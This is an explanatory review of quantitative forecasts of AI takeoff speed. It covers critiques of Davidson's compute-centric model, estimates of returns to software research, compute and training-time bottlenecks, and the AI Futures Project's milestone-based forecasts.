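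GATE also lacks the most direct part of Davidson's loop, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. In GATE, research on chips and algorithms depends on how much money is spent on it, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%. For anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development long before it transforms the economy, GATE leaves out the main reason to expect a short takeoff.

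Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on cautious assumptions. The large economic gains arrive over roughly a decade. This period is not directly comparable to Davidson's three to five years because it tracks economic growth rather than the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. It also includes physical work, which the model assumes AI can do without robots.

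The two models are not independent, either. Epoch AI took the returns to hardware research from Davidson and the training needed for AGI from Cotra, whose work Davidson also used. The gap in GATE covers 55% of the distance between the largest existing training run and AGI, or about six orders of magnitude. *GATE* says the speed of automation depends mainly on this gap. If the gap is wrong in one model, it is probably wrong in both.

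Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, found that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He thought its assumptions in effect ignored AI that is faster or better than people. In GATE, training is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, so once AI can do them all, the planner stops training. The model is therefore a poor guide to the end of takeoff, where Davidson's model has the fastest progress. Epoch AI presents the results as the consequences of a set of assumptions, not as its forecast.

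### Objections to Davidson's model

One critic reviewed the code of Davidson's model and the conclusions Davidson drew from it. The critic mostly disputed the model's structure and had few complaints about particular inputs.

#### The curve below 20%

When the critic multiplied the training required for the hardest tasks by 1,000 and left the training required to reach 20% automation unchanged, the point when investors take notice, at 6% automation, came about two and a half years earlier. But evidence that the hardest tasks need more training is no obvious reason to expect AI to automate the easiest ones sooner.

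The cause is a shortcut in the code. It divides the gap between the 20% mark and full automation into seven equal steps on a log scale, then places every other point on the curve a fixed number of those steps below full automation. The 5% mark is nine and a half steps down. If the requirement for AGI rises from 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁹ and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven, the 20% mark stays at 10³². But each step is larger, so the 5% mark falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ operations to about 3 × 10²⁹.

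The critic rewrote the code so that the points below 20% no longer depended on the gap above it. Takeoff in this example then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. In a second example, where one clever trick takes AI from 20% to 100% with almost no extra training, the rewritten code changed the length of takeoff by only about a month. Full automation came 3.4 years earlier with the rewritten code, compared with little more than one year earlier with the original.

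A defender of the original code can reply that tasks close together above the 20% mark may well be close together below it too. The critic accepted this possibility and did not claim that the new curve was right. The objection is sound, but it weakens the model's dates more than its estimate that takeoff would last a few years.

#### Changing one input at a time

The rule that a longer takeoff brings AGI sooner holds when only the gap changes, but whatever makes the gap wide may also change other things. For instance, if AI is hard to fit into most jobs, the remaining human tasks may slow research more, and letting AI think for longer may not be worthwhile.

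The critic tried this combination. The gap widened to seven orders of magnitude, ρ for research fell from −0.5 to −1.25, and longer thinking could no longer replace training. Takeoff became longer and AGI arrived later, even though the amount of training AGI needed had not changed.

Davidson's rule is still correct about the gap alone, but someone who has just learned that takeoff will be slow can't safely rely on it without also asking why it will be slow.

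#### Whether a long takeoff requires very hard AGI

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. AI was already improving quickly in 2023 and would probably improve faster after the 20% mark. Takeoff could therefore last longer than ten years only if full automation were far harder than partial automation, which was itself well beyond 2023's AI. Davidson had difficulty getting the model to produce a takeoff that long unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ operations.

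The critic replied that progress might not stay fast. Developers might automate the easy tasks and then run short of good data for the hard ones. Disappointed investors might withdraw, and takeoff could take a long time even if AGI did not need an extreme amount of computation. The model cannot produce this case because it does not account for data limits and assumes that investors keep paying.

The objection weakens the claim but doesn't change the median much. Davidson listed both omissions among the model's limitations, and he gave a one-in-five chance of a takeoff longer than ten years. The premise about the AI of 2023 is also out of date. It relied on AI's revenue of under $100 billion a year, which was a poor measure of what AI could do even then.

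#### New tasks

Davidson suggested that users who expect automation to create new kinds of work could raise the AGI training requirement to cover that work, and lower ρ so that the remaining human tasks hold back output more. The critic pointed out that this is circular, because the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts. Users would have to know the length of takeoff to choose the inputs meant to predict it.

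The problem is small if takeoff is short, since few new kinds of work can appear in two or three years, but it is serious for the simulation's longest takeoffs.

#### Whether the model resembles the world

The critic's broadest complaint is that Davidson's list of omissions, each marked as making takeoff faster or slower, is useful only if the rest of the model is roughly right. If someone predicted how many meals a person will eat next week by multiplying that person's number of children by a random number, it would be pointless to add that the prediction is too low if people are hungrier than usual, because the formula has nothing to do with eating. The critic wanted Davidson to argue that the rest of the model is roughly right and to state the conditions under which it would not be.

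The model's links between research, better algorithms, larger training runs and more capable AI are real, and people have measured some of them. But nobody has checked the full chain against a past takeoff, because there has never been one. The 10,000 runs vary the inputs but keep the same equations, so the percentiles reflect Davidson's doubts about the inputs but not about the equations. His wider personal forecast makes some allowance for this, but he set the amount by judgment.

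## Whether AI can keep accelerating through better software alone

In the Full Takeoff Model, progress is fastest near the end of takeoff, when AI does almost all AI research. Software matters most at that stage because it can improve faster than the supply of chips can grow. To see how far software alone could go, researchers ask what would happen if AI did all AI research with a fixed stock of chips. If progress kept accelerating, the rest of takeoff might last only months, and superintelligence might follow within a year of AGI, as Davidson guessed in 2023. If progress slowed, the rest of takeoff would depend on new chips.

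Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone. They define software as everything in AI development except hardware, so it includes training data and the tools around a model. They think an explosion is more likely than an analysis with a fixed supply of chips suggests, because in practice the supply would keep growing.

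The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the first expert-level AI may cost much more to run. Eth and Davidson point out that if it has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

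### When progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with AIs that write research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

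Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

Improvements get harder to find in both examples. Progress slows in the first because the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce does. The general condition follows from the relationship that Davidson used in 2023:

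software efficiency = a constant × (all research done so far)ʳ

1. To double efficiency, the AIs have to multiply the total research done so far by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.
3. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many AIs, which do research twice as fast.
4. Dividing the extra research by the extra speed gives the time for the next doubling:

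time for next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for last doubling

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 6 months |

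If r is 1.25, Davidson's 2023 estimate for software, the formula implies infinite efficiency in under eight months. Nobody in this debate expects that, because software must eventually approach some limit, and r would fall below 1 as it did.

The prediction of infinite growth also depends on the shape of economists' usual formula, in which each doubling multiplies the growth rate by the same factor when r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a milder case that this formula leaves out, in which each tenfold gain adds the same amount to the growth rate. Progress then keeps speeding up and overtakes any exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

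An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. They think the best AI now gains roughly that much in a year from software, chips and spending combined.

### Whether harder research rules out acceleration

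In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that runaway self-improvement is implausible, largely because good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow AI down.

The value of r already accounts for research getting harder, so rising difficulty alone does not settle the question. At an r of 1.25, progress still accelerates even though each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the last. Chips, for example, improved so much over those decades that Eth and Davidson put r for hardware at about 7 historically, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The history of chips supports Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but the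 difficulty did not rise fast enough to bring r below 1.

Thorstad also makes an argument that estimates of r do not address. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If AI's intelligence rises in the same way, a very large gain in efficiency might make AI only somewhat smarter. Ord makes a related point. He calls the kind of growth in the formula a labour explosion, because it multiplies the number of AI workers without making any of them smarter. But he regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that brought larger gains.

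Whether performance is growing linearly also depends on the scale used to measure it. A 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet seen AI do all AI research, so the estimates come from research by people. If software efficiency and cumulative research have both been growing steadily, r is one growth rate divided by the other. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

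| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical 28% annual improvement in algorithms by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to image recognition because it was the closest to the most advanced AI, but even there Epoch AI's range was 0.8 to 2.4.

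The data have other weaknesses. The number of people in a field is a poor measure of research effort if their average ability changes. Most of the studies measured how much computation it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI workers depends on how much it takes to run one. Computing power also grew over the same period, so some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers may have come from more chips.

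Eth and Davidson thought that improvements the studies missed, such as new abilities and better use of finished models, would raise r to between 1 and 4. They then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips would be fixed, and within that range progress could either speed up or slow down.

#### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the corrections one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

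| Consideration | r after the correction |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training can also produce more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements are gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

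The final value of r is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions almost cancel. The first correction doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final value would be below 1. Forethought allowed for values from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

#### Estimates from 2026

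Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

Two newer estimates are closer to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates an r of about 1, using figures in which training efficiency and research inputs (including computing power for experiments) both triple each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, using figures in which AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold.

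These results depend heavily on how fast software is improving, which is disputed. At Ho's figure of tenfold a year, the same growth in staff would give an r of about 2.7. However, any gains that depend on growing computing power would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

Tadepalli also argues that r alone is not enough. The usual formula assumes that enough weak researchers can equal a brilliant one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes cheaper to run and learns more kinds of research task, both fast enough. If AI only became cheaper, the tasks left to people would hold research back. Learning more tasks without becoming cheaper would spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly.

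To measure the second kind of progress, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimates the return on this kind of progress at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so the number of tasks AI can do looks less likely to slow progress than the cost of running it. The calculation assumes that research tasks have the same mix of lengths as METR's tests and that only long tasks are hard.

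Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

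The model also shows that progress could start to sustain itself before AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that progress is not yet self-sustaining. A one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI ability would have to make research about 15% more productive, and a generous estimate for recent models is 9%.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Even if r is above 1, progress might accelerate too gently to matter or run into limits almost at once. Forethought therefore simulated how far software progress would go. The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour.

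#### The initial speed-up

Research would speed up by less than 900 times, because the AIs would duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips. Forethought collected several estimates of how much faster software would improve. Five AI researchers' overall estimates imply a speed-up of about tenfold, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement together imply 28-fold. Interviews by the AI Futures Project pointed to 21-fold, and a simple economic formula gave 15-fold.

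Davidson and Houlden cautiously chose a median of eight, with a range from two to 32, partly because earlier AI would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

#### The distance to the limits

Forethought assumed that training the first AI of this kind would take about 10²⁸ operations. A human brain does perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so AI training might become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden estimated this part of the possible improvement at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

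Davidson and Houlden added another four to ten orders of magnitude because human learning is probably far from the best possible. People do not live long enough to learn from as much data as their brains could use, and they spend most of their time on things unrelated to their profession. Brain cells can adjust connections based only on nearby activity, while a training algorithm can adjust a whole network at once. This brings the total distance to six to 16 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden call this a massive remaining uncertainty, and several of the gains on their list are little more than guesses.

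In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit of software improvement. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software is only a sixth of the way to that limit.

#### The results

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

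The years here measure overall AI progress, from software and computing power together. Forethought attributed half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

The 60% chance in the first result depends mostly on the initial speed-up, because the result requires hardly any further acceleration. If software improved eight times as fast for a year without speeding up further, it would make eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress. An r somewhat below 1 would lower the 60% chance but would not rule out several years of progress in one year.

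In the median case, acceleration is very gentle. Forethought assumed that doubling the number of AI researchers makes software progress only about 1.23 times as fast. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software then takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% by the simple formula above. Ten years of progress in one year would need either a larger initial speed-up or both distant limits and an r that stayed well above 1 for a long time. Davidson and Houlden ruled out 30 years of progress in a year unless someone found a fundamentally new approach to AI.

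The simulation begins when research suddenly becomes fully automated. In another version, AI increasingly helps with research over five years. The chance of three years' progress within one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32%. Forethought gave this version a higher r and more distant limits because it starts earlier, when software has further to go and improvements are easier to find.

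#### What this means for the length of takeoff

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold each year, so three years of progress at that rate would increase it by three orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess is that the whole gap between partial and full automation is four orders of magnitude. If AI took over all AI research a quarter of the way across that gap, the remaining three orders of magnitude might take about a year.

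The argument that AI can keep accelerating through better software alone assumes that progress in AI research carries over to all other cognitive work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. An AI can quickly test a faster algorithm on a computer. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, useful feedback may be slow, unreliable and expensive. AI research could then keep accelerating while AI's progress in other fields barely sped up. Takeoff across all cognitive tasks would take longer than takeoff within AI research, and the extra time would depend on how quickly AI could get data from the outside world.

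### Whether experiments would hold research back

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a company has 1,000 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments. The extra researchers can think harder about which experiments to run, but at some point this may stop helping.

How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on how well labour can substitute for it, which the Full Takeoff Model represents with a parameter, ρ. If the two count equally in research and combine by that model's formula, even unlimited labour would raise research output at most fourfold at a ρ of −0.5. The limit would be 32-fold at −0.2, and there would be no limit at zero or above. Forethought set ρ at zero for software research, so in its simulation a shortage of computing power can slow research down but can't stop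 it from speeding up.

#### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 when ρ is zero and lower when ρ is negative. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips would prevent one, unless software were so easy to improve that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, an exception they find fairly implausible.

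The first method uses computing power itself. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with a 2.6% rise in computation per employee (an elasticity of substitution of 2.58), so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

The second method counts experiments close in size to the largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies did not respond by shifting from these experiments to hiring more people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

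The two methods give different results because they assume different things about how large researchers' experiments need to be. The first is more suitable if small experiments stay just as useful when the best models get bigger, and the second is more suitable if useful experiments have to grow along with those models.

The data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, so the second method can hardly show how companies would change that number when prices changed. The assumed proportion is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and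 development computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

The first method is also sensitive to its assumptions. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. Later, together with Cunningham and colleagues, they called these findings inconclusive. The group suggests a better test, in which companies would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and measure each team's progress.

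#### Davidson's replies

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would slow research but doubt that it would stop an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power needed for experiments at the level of the best models, since that level rises too. If a company puts every gain in efficiency into a more capable model, it can't run more experiments at the new model's level than it could at the old model's.

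Researchers might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, being good at such predictions does not affect whether progress accelerates, but getting steadily better at them would have the same effect as adding experiments. Small experiments may also give the wrong answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which a small test would have undervalued the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when computing power grows with them, so progress with a fixed supply of chips would stall however good the researchers were.

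AI researchers could also waste less computing power by looking for bugs before starting an experiment, choosing more promising ideas, and stopping each run as soon as the answer is clear. They might put more effort into methods that need little computation, such as better prompts and tools for finished models. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might also replace machine learning with something that needs no training at all, though this is speculation.

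Forethought replies that software has kept improving quickly even though the number of experiments researchers can run at the size of the best models has barely grown, because those models have grown along with the supply of chips. If extra researchers were useless without more large experiments, hiring them should have done little good. This is the best of the replies, since it addresses the kind of experiment that the objection depends on. But the evidence comes from teams growing two- or threefold a year, and AI might multiply research labour by hundreds. Labour could substitute well for experiments at first and hardly at all later on.

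### The time needed to train each model

A better algorithm may have its full effect only when developers train a new model with it, and some training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Unlimited computing power for experiments would not remove this delay. Faster research would be of little use if each new generation of the AI systems doing the research still came three months after the last.

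Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the generation time. If it is fixed, progress can be very fast but can't become infinite, however much better each generation is than the last. Progress can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If there is a minimum generation time, faster-than-exponential growth will probably end when that minimum is reached.

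If each round of training took at least three months, takeoff could not happen in a few weeks, but it could still happen in a year. For example, if better software made each new model equivalent to one trained with ten times as much computation, four rounds of training would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 12 months.

Developers could also shorten training runs. In an example from Eth and Davidson, algorithms become 30 times as efficient and a run takes two months. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to make the AI more capable. Each gain in ability would then be smaller but arrive sooner. Eth and Davidson think companies would choose this if progress were fast, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather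 than prevent it.

Forethought added this trade to its simulation by requiring training time to halve each time the pace of software progress doubled. If software would otherwise have doubled five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, because one doubling goes to shortening training. This barely changed the chance of three years' progress in one year.

But this tests only the acceleration after research is fully automated. The eightfold jump at the start is already supposed to account for training time, and it is based largely on researchers' guesses. If the first AI researchers had to wait three months for each successor, they might not reach eight times the old pace.

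Chan and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to avoid some of the wait to train new models from scratch by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Shorter rounds of extra training already account for many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming, where AI can check its own attempts. It is unclear how far a developer could improve one model this way before having to train a new one.

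## Forecasts by milestone, from automated coding to all expert work

Estimates of r describe what happens once AI does all AI research. The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast the steps before and after that point, from automated programming to superintelligence. It divides takeoff by milestones instead of shares of tasks. It is hard to tell when AI could automate 20% of cognitive work, but a company would know whether it would rather lose its programmers or its coding AI.

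### Five milestones

The model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 uses these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher |
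| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

The interval from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI most closely matches Davidson's step from 20% to 100% of tasks. It probably starts later than Davidson's step, because AI that could replace every programmer at an AI company could presumably also do well over a fifth of other office work.

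The end points also differ slightly. In the model, AI counts as top-expert-dominating if it could do 95% of American remote jobs after three months of preparation. That leaves out a few jobs but requires a top expert's skill, while Davidson requires only a professional's. Half of the country's AI computing power must be enough to fill any tenth of those jobs, but the country doesn't need enough chips to fill them all at once. The milestone is therefore closer to what Davidson calls being able to perform tasks than to being able to automate them.

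Most of the group's published figures run on to superintelligence, which lies beyond the end of Davidson's interval.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company whose AI automates coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

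In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained the numbers behind the story. They started from a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this AI per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer.

For each step to the next milestone, they guessed how long the step would take if only people worked on software, with no help from AI and no growth in training compute. They then guessed how much AI would speed up that work at the start and end of the step. Dividing the human-only time by the speed-up gives the calendar time. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each year of work done, from a at the start to b at the end, the result is:

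calendar time = human-only time × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Time by this formula | Median in their simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months | 2 months |

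Under the formula, AI does 118 years of human work in about ten months. The simulation's median for the whole transition is longer, at 13 months (March 2027 to April 2028), because the medians of such skewed distributions do not generally add up to the median of the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

#### Where the human-only times come from

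The four-year estimate for the first step combines several cases. It includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, people might need about two years to build suitable training exercises, or about five if the training took much more computing power or required a scientific advance.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by supposing that ten years of research would produce AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce AI as good as its best. Those five years would multiply the total amount of research by 1.5. The gap in skill between the best researcher and a superintelligent one is twice as large, so the total would have to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19. If the climb from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same calculation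 would give 60 years.

The 95-year estimate comes from comparing the last step with the one before it. Its 80% range is 2.4 years to 1 million years.

#### Where the speed-ups come from

A superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways faster coding could help research, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts and giving the most urgent project all the chips for a while. Multiplying their guesses gave an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, which they rounded down to 5.

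For the superhuman researcher, they began with a company where everybody works 30 times as fast, so each person has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Extrapolating from small informal polls, they guessed that the shortage would reduce progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many workers would add a factor of about 3, and making everyone as good as the best researcher a factor of about 2.5. They then lowered the overall speed-up to 26 because the workforce would consist of near-identical copies. A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 after similar adjustments.

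They also tried the method they had used for the coder, listing separate gains and multiplying them. The result was 417, which they rejected as too high. This casts some doubt on their estimate of 5 for the coder, which depends on the same method.

The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 have the least support, because they are extrapolated from people's estimates of how much human researchers differ to AI far better than any human. In the main survey, eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared a company staffed entirely by its best people with one staffed by its median people. Their median estimate was that the first would do research 6.25 times as fast.

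The speed-ups in the formula are guesses, and halving all of them would double the length of takeoff to about 20 months. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected the first step to take about seven months and the second about a year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected four months for each.

The scenario and the forecast are not independent either. Lifland said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones, but it served mainly to explain the reasoning behind the story.

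### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced this method in December 2025. It simulates progress continuously, includes the growth of computing power, and has three stages:

1. AI learns to do all coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to find how much effective compute this takes.
2. AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher.
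3. AI improves itself after people have stopped contributing, until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group gives it a central role because faster coding soon stops helping when chips for experiments are scarce. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research even when the number of experiments barely grows.

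To see whether taste alone could make progress accelerate, the group asks how long it takes to double the factor by which AI speeds up research, and how long the next doubling takes. The ratio between the two depends on three quantities:

- how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median ones
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly better algorithms become harder to find

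In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The AI 2027 forecast had in effect assumed that each doubling would take about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about three months at AI 2027's ratio and 26 months at the new one. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The group based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

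The range around that median is wide. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in 17% the doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast. Takeoff in the full model is faster than these ratios suggest, because computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

#### The chance of a short takeoff

Lifland published the model's results with his own choice of inputs, and then adjusted them for what he thought it left out:

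| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

With his inputs, the median simulation takes about five years. His own median in early 2026 was two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one.

Most of Lifland's adjustment adds to the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years. AI could automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, none of which the model includes. These would take longer to have an effect than better software, but Lifland thought they could make a substantial difference within a few years. Companies could also move towards research that needs more thought and fewer experiments.

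Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its arrival dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff to appear during 2026, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any input. One such disagreement is about how takeoff speed depends on when AI arrives. In the model, as in Davidson's, takeoff tends to be fast in simulations where AI arrives early. Kokotajlo wondered whether takeoff might be even faster if AI arrived late, because developers would have far more chips by then.

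### Objections to the arrival dates

The most detailed criticism of the AI 2027 research is about when superhuman coders would arrive, not how long takeoff would last afterwards. In it, a computational physicist worked through the code for the separate arrival forecast, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025).

In one version of that forecast, AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, with each later doubling taking 10% less time. The doublings add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. When a reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

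The critic found the shape of the curve poorly justified. Two curves fitted the existing measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a time horizon of only a few months. When the critic applied the forecast's equation for AI assistance to past years, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

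The group accepted several corrections, but replied at the time that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. With the new model's median inputs, they arrive in December 2031, about five years later than in the comparable version of the old forecast. Two of those five years come from giving less weight to AI's help before coding is fully automated, where the AI Futures Project conceded two mistakes:

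- **Diminishing returns.** The old forecast assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. It ignored the fact that improvements become harder to find.
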